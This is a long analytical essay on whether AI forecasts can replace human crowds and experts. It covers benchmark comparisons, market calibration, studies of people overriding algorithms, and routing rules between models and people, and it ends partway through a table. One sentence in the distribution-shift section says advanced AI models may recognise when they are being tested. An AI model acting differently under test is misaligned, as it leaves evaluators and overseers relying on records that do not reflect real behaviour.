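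A reader of an earlier post by the Forecasting Research Institute complained that comparing a single language model with the median of a crowd was unfair to AI. That is less of a problem with the current leaders. Cassi's system, like the crowd median, combines several forecasts. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, discards what is irrelevant or out of date, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then uses their reasoning to produce a final probability.

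### The 2024 baseline

The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from the ones the 2026 systems answered. To compare the two groups, the institute estimates each question's difficulty and adjusts the scores for it.

Suppose the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.10 on the 2024 questions, where a typical forecaster would have scored 0.15, and a new system scores 0.08 on questions where a typical forecaster would score 0.12. The system has the better raw score, but the superforecasters rank higher because they beat the typical forecaster by 0.05, while the system beat the typical forecaster by only 0.04. If the institute has overestimated the difficulty of the 2024 questions by 0.02, the order reverses. The institute acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

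Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Project and sells superforecasters' forecasts, regards this as a serious flaw. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the baseline is a snapshot of people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. The company also objects to the questions because its clients ask about new situations with little data. The institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, and Good Judgment points out that anyone could approach these with sports databases and climate records.

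Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Project's own research supports the objection about teams. The median forecast of people who worked alone captures some of what a team would gain, but probably not all of it. The objection about updating is weaker, because neither side can use later news if both forecast on the same day, and an AI system can also update its forecasts, more often and at less cost than a team of people. The complaint about the questions limits what the benchmark can show, but it doesn't cast doubt on the result for the questions the benchmark includes.

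Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who pointed out that if enough AI systems take the test, one will eventually pass by luck. Luck could explain a single narrow win, but it is less likely to explain why several systems from different companies approached the human score within a few months.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The new human score would remove most of the extrapolation. Good Judgment replied that the results of another one-off exercise would also go out of date, and proposed a continuing public competition in which both sides update their forecasts on questions chosen by decision-makers.

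### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, already runs a competition with fresh human forecasts. In its FutureEval series, anyone can enter a bot (a program that forecasts without human help), and a team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions. Metaculus reports that in the spring 2026 season, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions and the professionals on 99 of those. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

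Metaculus chose the ten bots that had done best on the questions the professionals didn't answer, which avoids picking bots that were merely lucky on the questions used for the comparison. It then took the median of each team's probabilities (and, for numerical questions, the average of their distributions) and calculated a head-to-head score. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened).

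The score is the bots' logarithmic score minus the professionals'. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. For example, if the bots gave a 70% chance to what happened and the professionals gave it 80%, the bots score −13.

The last column of the table converts each season's average score into a probability. It shows the probability the bots would have given, at that score, to an outcome that occurred and that the professionals had put at 70%. The results up to spring 2026 are from Metaculus, and the summer score is from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

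| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval | Bots' probability when professionals gave 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 63% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | 70% |

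For four seasons the bots made no clear progress against the professionals, and then most of the gap disappeared in less than a year. Even at the end of the spring interval least favourable to the bots, they would have given about 67% where the professionals gave 70%. The spring result therefore rules out a large human lead on questions like these, which a finding of "no significant difference" usually does not do.

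The summer score is closer to zero but less certain. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much 93.5% of the time. Such a small gap with that p-value implies an uncertainty of about six points either way, compared with less than four in spring. The interval in the table comes from this calculation. The summer result alone is therefore compatible with a modest lead for either side. Chance could also easily have produced the change from spring to summer.

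In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The logarithmic score can produce this pattern when one side is slightly more confident. If the professionals say 95% and the bots say 90%, the professionals gain 5 points each time the event happens and lose 69 when it doesn't. With these forecasts, the professionals break even if the event happens about 93% of the time. Counting wins would have put the professionals comfortably ahead, but an overseer who bore the losses from unexpected outcomes would have been nearly indifferent between the two groups.

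Individual professionals remained ahead of individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot, and in summer four did. Part of their lead came from the ranking method, which adds up points across questions and so penalises a bot that misses some. One bot, Preseen-Chestnut, averaged as many points per question as some of the best professionals but answered only 71 of the 99 questions and finished 15th. Pooling forecasts seems to have helped the bots. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, and the team of ten bots scored −1.25.

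In spring, teams of two to ten bots all did about equally well, but larger teams scored worse, with scores levelling off at around 50 bots. In summer, the ten best bots together scored −0.26, while all 274 together scored −12.08. The weaker bots probably share many of their errors. Metaculus ran 62 of the 173 spring bots with the same instructions, changing mainly the language model. The Good Judgment Project had also done better by favouring its most accurate human forecasters than by averaging everyone. An overseer who pooled every available model in summer 2026 would have got a score typical of 2024 and might have concluded that AI still couldn't compete.

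AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that they held five of the top ten places in August 2026, including first. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he has since changed his mind. He works with Preseen, a company that builds forecasting systems. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. The FutureEval results support "equals" but not yet "beats", at least against a professional team.

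### Does the crowd still add information?

When a model and a crowd are equally accurate, the average of their forecasts is more accurate than either one unless they make the same errors. This is therefore the case in which dropping the crowd is hardest to justify on grounds of accuracy, even if the model is far cheaper. If each has a Brier score of 0.100 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average scores 0.090. With a correlation of 0.95, it scores 0.0975, so the benefit may be small.

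In an early test, *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024) compared the median forecast of 12 language models with that of 925 people on 31 questions from a forecasting tournament, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Two models then saw the human median and revised their forecasts, which improved by 17% to 28%, but averaging the original human and model forecasts worked better. Like the doctors with AI assistants, those models gained from a second opinion but didn't give it the right weight. They were far weaker than today's models, so the size of the gain is out of date.

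The AIA Forecaster, the system whose cautious forecasts Alur and colleagues improved by extremizing, matched the superforecasters on an earlier set of ForecastBench questions. Alur and colleagues then compared it with a harder benchmark, the prices in liquid prediction markets, where many people trade and mistakes cost them money. The system alone was less accurate than the market price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone.

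This result counts against deferring to either the model or the market alone. The market was more accurate than the model, but adding the model's forecasts improved on the market price.

Combining two human crowds can also produce better forecasts than either crowd alone. Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared Good Judgment's superforecasters with the prediction market Polymarket on central bank decisions and found the superforecasters more accurate. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, but Advisor Perspectives (2026) also reports that superforecasters beat Polymarket, and that a mixture weighted 60% to the superforecasters and 40% to the market beat both. The mixture would probably do slightly worse on new questions, because its weights were chosen to fit past results. Still, if a market adds information to the superforecasters' forecasts, a model that only matches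 the superforecasters' accuracy probably lacks some of that information.

A model may match the crowd by relying on it. *Not So Fast* describes a *Financial Times* test of an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The system matched the market's performance, but its written explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices. Combining such a system with the market would add very little, as with the copying panel.

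Good Judgment contrasts this with its superforecasters, who gave a 100% chance of a rate cut in September 2025 when the market's figure was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but if the market's figure was 93%, the superforecasters' Brier score was better by only 0.005. Had there been no cut, their score would have been worse than the market's by 0.135, enough to cancel about 27 such successes. Good Judgment also says its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. That longer record is better evidence than the September forecast.

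The most direct test would be to pool the bots and professionals in FutureEval and see whether the combined team beats each group alone. Until someone does that, it seems most likely that a skilled crowd still slightly improves a good model's forecasts on questions of this kind. Whether the improvement is worthwhile depends on how much the crowd's forecast costs. Alexander writes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, whereas market prices are free but exist for relatively few questions. An overseer who has a liquid market price should therefore normally combine it with the model's forecast. An overseer without one should hire a team only if a small gain in accuracy could change an expensive decision, or if the question is unlike those on which models have been shown to forecast well.

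### Where crowds need correcting

Before combining a crowd's forecast with a model's, the overseer needs to know whether events happen about as often as the crowd's probabilities imply. One useful source is the study Tabarrok welcomed, published in *PNAS* in October 2026 by Justin Dickerson, Hila Shinitzky and colleagues at Tel Aviv University. It used 1,014,122 forecasts on resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering ten years and 12 subjects. These crowds are mostly open to anyone, so the findings apply less directly to superforecasters.

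The study's preprint, *The knowability of the future*, emphasises that calibration appears early, while information is still scarce. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the probabilities were already calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. Forecasts then became more accurate mainly because participants got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. In Murphy's decomposition, reliability was good early and resolution grew, so an early price is usually less informative to an overseer than a later one.

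The exceptions were in subjects where decisions matter most. NEWSru.co.il reports that the platforms overestimated the chances of events connected with wars, international relations and technology, and underestimated those connected with elections. The psychologist Michael Gilead, who led the team, discusses how emotions distort security forecasts in an interview, *החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות* (ויסברג, 2026). Fear could make a war seem likelier than it is. Another possible cause is that people like to bet on dramatic events, though most tense situations end without one.

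*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analyzed 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest markets. On Kalshi, calibration varied with the subject, the time remaining and the size of the trades, and the effect of time differed between subjects. Together, these factors explained 87% of the variation. The main pattern was underconfidence, with prices too close to 50%.

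If a market underestimates a whole class of events, multiplying its odds by a constant can correct this. Underconfidence needs a different correction, called extremizing, which raises the odds to a power. The table uses 1.5 for both the constant and the power, only as an illustration.

| Market price | Odds multiplied by 1.5 | Odds raised to the power 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 11% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% |
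| 80% | 86% | 89% |

The two corrections give similar results for an event priced at 80%, but they move a 20% price in opposite directions. An overseer who knows only that a market gets elections wrong could therefore make its forecasts worse by trying to correct them. She needs a reliability table for the kind of question she faces, with enough past cases at both low and high prices.

The crowd tends to overestimate the probability of war, so the correction for wars goes in the opposite direction. Dividing the odds by 1.5 would lower a market price of 20% to 14%, which would change the decision of someone who acts at a threshold of 15%. Averaging the market's forecast with a model's won't necessarily remove the bias, because a model that relies on market prices inherits it.

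## Should people be free to overrule the model, or should a rule decide who judges which case?

In most workplaces, one person sees the model's estimate and then decides. Under this design, called discretion, a manager who hears that logs are jamming under the bridge can clear the campground even if the model estimates only a 15% chance of a flood. Under routing, a rule fixed in advance assigns each case to either the model or people. The manager's agency might let the model decide when it estimates the chance of a flood at below 5% or above 60%, and have a panel decide the cases in between.

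Discretion lets people use information the model lacks, including information nobody anticipated. But it improves decisions only if they override the model in the right cases.

### Hiring managers and a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (*Discretion in Hiring*, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. Turnover was a constant problem, with a median stay of only 99 days, so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed.

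Introducing the test made hires stay about 25% longer. To find out whether managers improved on the test by overriding it, the researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired someone over a better-rated applicant who went unhired. Suppose a manager has five green applicants, three yellow and two red, and hires one green and one yellow. She has chosen the yellow applicant over four greens, which counts as four exceptions. Hiring both reds would have produced the maximum of 16, because each would have been chosen over eight better-rated people. Her exception rate is therefore 4/16, or 25%. The average in the study was 22%.

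Managers who overrode the test more often made worse hires. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, overriding the test one standard deviation more often was associated with job stays about 6% shorter. If managers had overridden the test only when they knew something it didn't measure, those who did so more often should have made better hires.

The researchers could not see job offers, so a manager would appear to have ignored the test if all her green applicants had turned her down. As a check, they followed applicants whom a manager had passed over one month and hired later. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired first, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. Managers also did not seem to be giving up longer stays to get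 faster workers, at least among the quarter of hires whose output the firms had recorded.

These managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that a manager's private impressions may be worth more in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

### Judging an override when the other outcome is missing

Bail is harder to study. A defendant held in jail can't miss a court date or commit a crime on the street, so nobody learns whether releasing him would have been safe. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* notes that in such settings a mistake is visible only after a lenient decision.

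In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) got around this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges in New York City. Suppose two judges are randomly assigned similar defendants, and one releases 90 of every 100 while the other releases 80. The outcomes of the lenient judge's 90 are all known, so an algorithm can pick ten of them to jail. If the remaining 80 commit fewer crimes than the strict judge's 80, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judge. In the researchers' simulations, the algorithm could cut crime by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to about 42% fewer people without more crime. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that a key problem is that judges respond to noise as if it were signal.

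*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases in a mid-Atlantic city where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation before deciding. The judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained.

A judge may override the algorithm just because she is more lenient, which doesn't show whether she is more accurate, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 18% of those miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm would have released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The judge jailed some of that group, so the group's misconduct rate has to be estimated from other judges' decisions about defendants with similarly low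 scores. If judges who release 80% of these defendants see misconduct by 13% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see 14%, extending the line to 100% gives 15% for the whole group. In that case, the judge's overrides raised the misconduct rate by three percentage points, from 15% to 18%. The estimate depends on extending the line correctly, which is easier here because many judges release nearly everyone with a low score.

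On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done no worse by choosing their overrides at random.

The more accurate judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the rest, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court can't identify these judges by counting overrides. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the less accurate judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone awaiting trial had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

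Limiting overrides to the judges who are good at them is difficult because those judges are hard to identify. Even with an average of about 600 cases for each of the 62 judges, most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to show reliably who was good.

Judges may also follow or reject a recommendation for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that it protected judges from some of the blame if the defendant later committed a crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations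 to detain just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed.

### Screeners who caught faulty scores

The best evidence for discretion comes from a child-abuse hotline where staff use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. For a time, some of the scores were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow those scores, even when overriding them required a supervisor's approval.

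According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), the software had miscalculated inputs about families' past contact with child welfare services, but staff could look up the correct information in the agency's data systems. Their position was much like that of someone who knows about the professor's broken leg. The hiring managers and most of the judges seem to have relied more on impressions. An organisation's rules could therefore allow an override only if the person names a specific fact that the model lacked or had wrong.

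### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice

In 2015 the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to abandon a model after seeing it make mistakes. In their experiments, people chose to rely on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person.

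The opposite error is automation bias, trusting a computer's output without checking it. Someone may act on a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence, or miss a problem because the computer raised no alarm.

People commonly reject good advice and commonly accept bad advice, but in recent data they lose more by rejecting good advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. When the AI disagreed with a person, the person switched to its answer 34% of the time if the AI was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. The AI was right in most disagreements, so out of every 100 cases people rejected good advice in about 14 and accepted bad advice in about three.

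People may reject good advice because they distrust the AI or because they overrate their own judgment. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), members of the public checked factual statements with the help of an AI's probability, and overconfidence was the main problem. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting their overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight they gave the AI would have added only 0.1. In an earlier study by Agarwal, Moehring and others, radiologists instead judged their own abilities fairly well but gave the AI too little weight.

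Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports that the radiologists also often counted evidence twice, because they didn't account for the AI having used the same evidence. On average they did no better with the AI than without it, although the AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of them.

One proposed remedy is to exaggerate the AI's confidence. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) describes experiments in which doing so, for example by showing people 80% when the AI's estimate was 70%, raised their accuracy by about 2% to 6%. This only works if the AI is usually right, and people may learn to discount its numbers. The overseer also no longer sees a calibrated estimate.

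A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone covers 106 experiments with human–AI teams. On average, the teams did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the people alone or the AI alone. Teams tended to gain when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to lose when the AI was more accurate. The fact-checking experiment fits this pattern, since people were right 68.9% of the time without the AI and 72.3% with it, but would have been right 73.3% of the time had they always followed the AI.

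These averages are a reason to doubt that a person with the final say will improve on a more accurate model. She may still know something useful, though, as the weather forecasters did.

### How a system learns which cases to hand over

Routing uses a rule, rather than a person's choice, to decide who judges each case. Online platforms do this when a model removes obviously prohibited posts and moderators judge the ambiguous ones. The simplest rule sends people the cases the model is least certain about, but some of those are just as hard for people.

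"Learning to defer" is a method that also takes the person's accuracy into account. (Here it is the system that defers, by handing a case to a person.) Nalisnick and colleagues give the ideal rule for making as few errors as possible. With x for everything the system knows about a case, it should hand the case over if

P(the person is right | x) > P(the model's most likely answer is right | x).

The system has to apply this rule before the person has seen the case, so it needs to predict how well she will do. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show how to train a classifier that learns both sides of the comparison at once. The training data are past cases with the features, the correct answer and the expert's answer. The classifier gives a score to each possible answer and one more to "defer", and the scores add up to one. In the simplest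 version, the penalty on each training case is

−log(score of the correct answer) − R × log(score of "defer"),

where R is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if she was wrong. The first term is the usual penalty for training a classifier. The second pushes up the "defer" score on the kinds of cases that the expert gets right.

Suppose that 70% of X-rays with certain features show pneumonia, and a radiologist reads 80% of them correctly. The scores that minimise the average penalty are proportional to 0.7 for "pneumonia", 0.3 for "no pneumonia" and 0.8 for "defer", or 39%, 17% and 44% after dividing by their sum. "Defer" scores highest, so the radiologist reads the X-ray. If she read only 60% of them correctly, "pneumonia" would score 44% and "defer" 38%, so the system would answer "pneumonia" itself. With enough data and a flexible enough classifier, training therefore leads to the ideal rule,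 which is what "consistent" means in the paper's title.

The radiologist can be right more often than the model's best answer only if she uses information that isn't in the model's input, such as a conversation with the patient. The system can learn from past cases that she tends to do well on certain kinds of X-ray, but it can't tell which patient has told her something important. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the system must be calibrated finely enough to identify which cases the person judges better and which the model does. This becomes more demanding as the person's expertise grows, and may be impossible when she relies on information the system can't observe. Routing therefore works worst for cases like an unforeseen broken leg.

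### Why a fixed rule can do worse than both sides

Learning to defer needs a record of the model's and the person's answers to the same cases. An organisation without one might use a simple rule, such as averaging the two probabilities or following whichever is more confident. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves that any such rule can be less accurate than the less accurate of the two, even when both are perfectly calibrated.

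The theorem covers any deterministic rule that turns calibrated probabilities from two or more forecasters into a yes-or-no decision. Peng and colleagues call a rule "reliable" if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate forecaster on every set of cases. They prove that every reliable rule essentially always follows the same forecaster, so any other rule will do worse than the least accurate forecaster on some set of cases.

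In the following example, built with the method of their proof, a model and a panel forecast whether it will rain on 32 different days. Each predicts rain if it puts the chance above 50%.

| Model | Panel | Days | Days with rain | Model right | Panel right | Average right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 25% | 80% | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 100% | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
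| 100% | 80% | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 100% | 25% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 25% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 32 | 26 | 28 | 28 | 26 |

Both are calibrated. For example, the model gives 80% on 15 days, and it rains on 12 of them. Each is right on 28 days, but averaging their probabilities gives the right call on only 26, as does following the more confident of the two. Both rules fail on the six days in the first two rows. When one side gives 80% and the other gives 25%, the average is 52.5%, which means "rain", but here those days are always dry.

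Someone with the joint record would see this and call those days dry, making every call in the table right. But the same rule could fail badly in another town where the model and panel are also calibrated and it always rains when the model gives 80% and the panel gives 25%. Knowing only that the forecasts are calibrated isn't enough to distinguish the two towns.

The exception is complete certainty, because when a calibrated panel gives a 100% chance of rain, it always rains, whatever the model forecasts. An overseer can therefore follow the model except when the panel gives 0% or 100%. In the example, this corrects the model's mistake in the last row and raises the total to 29. Peng and colleagues compare this to sports in which an automated system makes only the clear-cut calls, such as whether a tennis ball was out. A forecast of 95% isn't enough, because it may be far from calibrated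 on the days when the other forecaster disagrees.

People's feelings of certainty rarely meet this standard. The fact-checkers were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false, so letting them overrule the AI whenever they felt certain would have done a lot of damage. The hotline staff had a much better basis for overriding a score because they could look up the correct figures.

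The theorem shows what can happen in the worst case but doesn't establish how often it happens. It also applies only to the accuracy of yes-or-no decisions. Under squared error, averaging can never do worse than the worse forecaster. In the rain example, averaging improves the Brier score from 0.098 to 0.068 while making the yes-or-no decisions less accurate. Averaging is therefore much less risky for an overseer who needs a probability than for one who needs a yes-or-no decision.

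### A second person instead of advice

Peng and colleagues point out that successful collaboration methods rely either on a joint record or on some independence between the judgments. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure that relies on independence. A person and an AI judge each case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

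This amounts to a majority vote of two people and an AI. If their errors are independent, each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, the majority is right with probability

pq + p²(1 − q) + p(1 − p)q.

The three terms cover the cases in which the first person and the AI are both right, only the first person is right, and only the AI is right. In the last two, the second person must also be right. With an AI that is right 80% of the time and people who are right 70% of the time, the vote is right 83% of the time. If the people are right only 60% of the time, the vote is right 74% of the time, and following the AI alone would be better. The vote beats this AI only if the people are right more than two-thirds of the time.

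In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It gained most when the AI was right and the first person was wrong. In those cases, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, while people who saw the AI's advice accepted it 34% of the time. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who saw the advice. Humans and AI evidently find some of the same cases difficult, so their errors aren't fully independent.

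Even when people were given explanations of the AI's reasoning, the voting procedure was clearly better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. Those three came from a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were right only 51% of the time on their own, so the second person was little better than chance.

The procedure needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. Berger and colleagues suggest giving this role to senior staff, who would see only the disputed cases. The procedure also ensures that at least one person independently reached each final answer, which may matter where the law requires human oversight.

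### Measuring when to automate, advise or hand over

The vote treats every case alike, but an overseer can often do better by measuring how people perform at each level of the AI's confidence. Agarwal and colleagues use a curve, V(x), which gives the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing a calibrated AI probability of x. The AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The overseer should automate a case if that probability is higher than V(x), and otherwise give it to a person. They call V a "sufficient statistic" because the overseer can assign cases by knowing how often people are right, without knowing why.

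In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 people judged 45,030 statements in total, with probabilities from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees it is right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People improved on the AI only when it was unsure. The best policy was to have people judge the statements with probabilities between 33% and 69% and automate the rest.

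The curve also shows how much of the AI's prediction to tell people. Suppose the AI gives half the statements a probability of 24% and the other half 81%. People who see the exact figure are right 76% of the time on average. If they learn only that the average is about 52%, they are right about 63% of the time. Exact figures help whenever the curve bends upwards, as it did here. It could bend the other way if confident predictions made people stop trying. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's prediction was certain than when it was 50%, but the information still raised their accuracy more than the reduced effort lowered it.

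In the second stage, new participants tried five designs, and the researchers compared the results with their predictions.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three confidence levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
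| AI decides the confident cases, people the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides the confident cases, people the rest with its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

In two of the designs, the AI decided the cases it was confident about and routed the rest to people. Both scored higher than the AI alone (73.3%), but people who saw the AI's advice on every case did not. Showing people the AI's probability for the cases routed to them made no detectable difference. A formula that combined people's own probabilities with the AI's scored 75.3%, so asking people for probabilities would have added little to simple routing.

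The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she sees. This wasn't quite true. People without the AI did better than predicted, probably because the statements on which the AI was confident were also easier for them. But every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the actual result. For the method to work in a workplace, people would also need to keep responding to the AI as they did when the curve was measured.

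On that assumption, an overseer can estimate the effect of a better model without running a new experiment. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. It judged 86.4% of the statements correctly, and its true accuracy was probably higher, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors they checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels. The best policy would still send 13.9% of the statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, but this would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. If people instead saw Sol's probability and made every decision themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

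Those checks may also become harder to get done well. Gérard Cachon, an operations economist quoted by Wharton Human AI Research, points out that reviewers have less reason to look carefully as errors become rarer, so an employer has to pay more to keep them attentive.

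## When does a good record stop being a guide to the next case?

A record is a guide to the next case only if that case resembles the ones in the record. The cut-offs that worked for fact-checking with GPT-4o, for example, are little help in deciding how to divide X-rays between radiologists and a different model. Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the cases in a record and the cases now being decided.

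### Four ways the next case can differ

A good record may stop being a guide when the inputs change, even if their link to the outcome stays the same. Suppose a flood model ignores how wet the soil is. In the past, when it gave a 10% chance of flooding, the soil was dry on half the nights and wet on the other half. The river flooded on 4% of the dry nights and 16% of the wet ones, which averages to 10%, so the model was calibrated. In an autumn when the soil is wet on nine nights in ten, the river will flood on about 15% of the nights when the model gives 10%, although the risk for each soil condition hasn't changed. Inputs can also fall outside the record, as when the river rises higher than ever measured.

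The link between a model's inputs and the outcome may change. If the county raises the bank beside the campground, a river level that used to cause a flood no longer does, and a model fitted to the old bank will give too many warnings. When a hospital buys a model from elsewhere, as many did with Epic's sepsis model, both this link and the mix of patients may differ from those in the data the model was fitted to.

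A good record can stop being a guide when the next question is of a new kind. For example, a model with a long record of predicting whether a river will flood tonight has no record of predicting whether it would flood if the county opened a relief channel.

Finally, the forecast may change what happens. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of a flood on each of ten nights, which would be correct if the town did nothing. The town lays sandbags each time, which halves the risk, so there are only about three floods. The model now looks overconfident. If someone relabels its 60% forecasts as 30% to correct this, and the town decides that 30% isn't worth the sandbags, the next ten such nights will bring about six floods.

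A record can also fail to carry over from tests to use, because advanced AI models may recognise when someone is testing them.

### Record-breaking weather

Weather offers a large test of inputs beyond the record. Physics-based models solve equations that hold at any temperature, while AI models learn from a few decades of past weather, so one might expect AI models to do badly when a place gets hotter than it has ever been. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this using ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which developers train most AI weather models. For each point on land and each month of the year, they found the most extreme values between 1979 and 2017. In 2020, temperatures and winds passed those values 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. (One heatwave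 counts many times, because it breaks records in many places.)

Across all weather, most of the AI models beat HRES, the European weather centre's high-resolution physics-based forecast. In record-breaking cases, HRES had smaller errors at almost every forecast range. The AI models' errors also grew as the weather broke the record by a wider margin, as if their forecasts had a soft ceiling near the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

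### The forecaster's dilemma

Looking only at cases in which a record was broken can produce much the same pattern without any such problem. Suppose that on certain days the temperature is equally likely to reach 36, 38 or 40 degrees, and the local record is 39. The best single forecast is 38. But a critic who looks only at the days that broke the record will find that this forecast was two degrees too low every time, and that a forecaster who always said 40 was exactly right.

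Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named and simulated this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. They drew 10,000 outcomes with an average of about zero and a standard deviation of about one, and scored three forecasters. The first made the best possible use of partial information, the second always forecast zero, and the third added 2.5 to the first one's forecast. The table gives their mean squared errors.

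| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best use of the information | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
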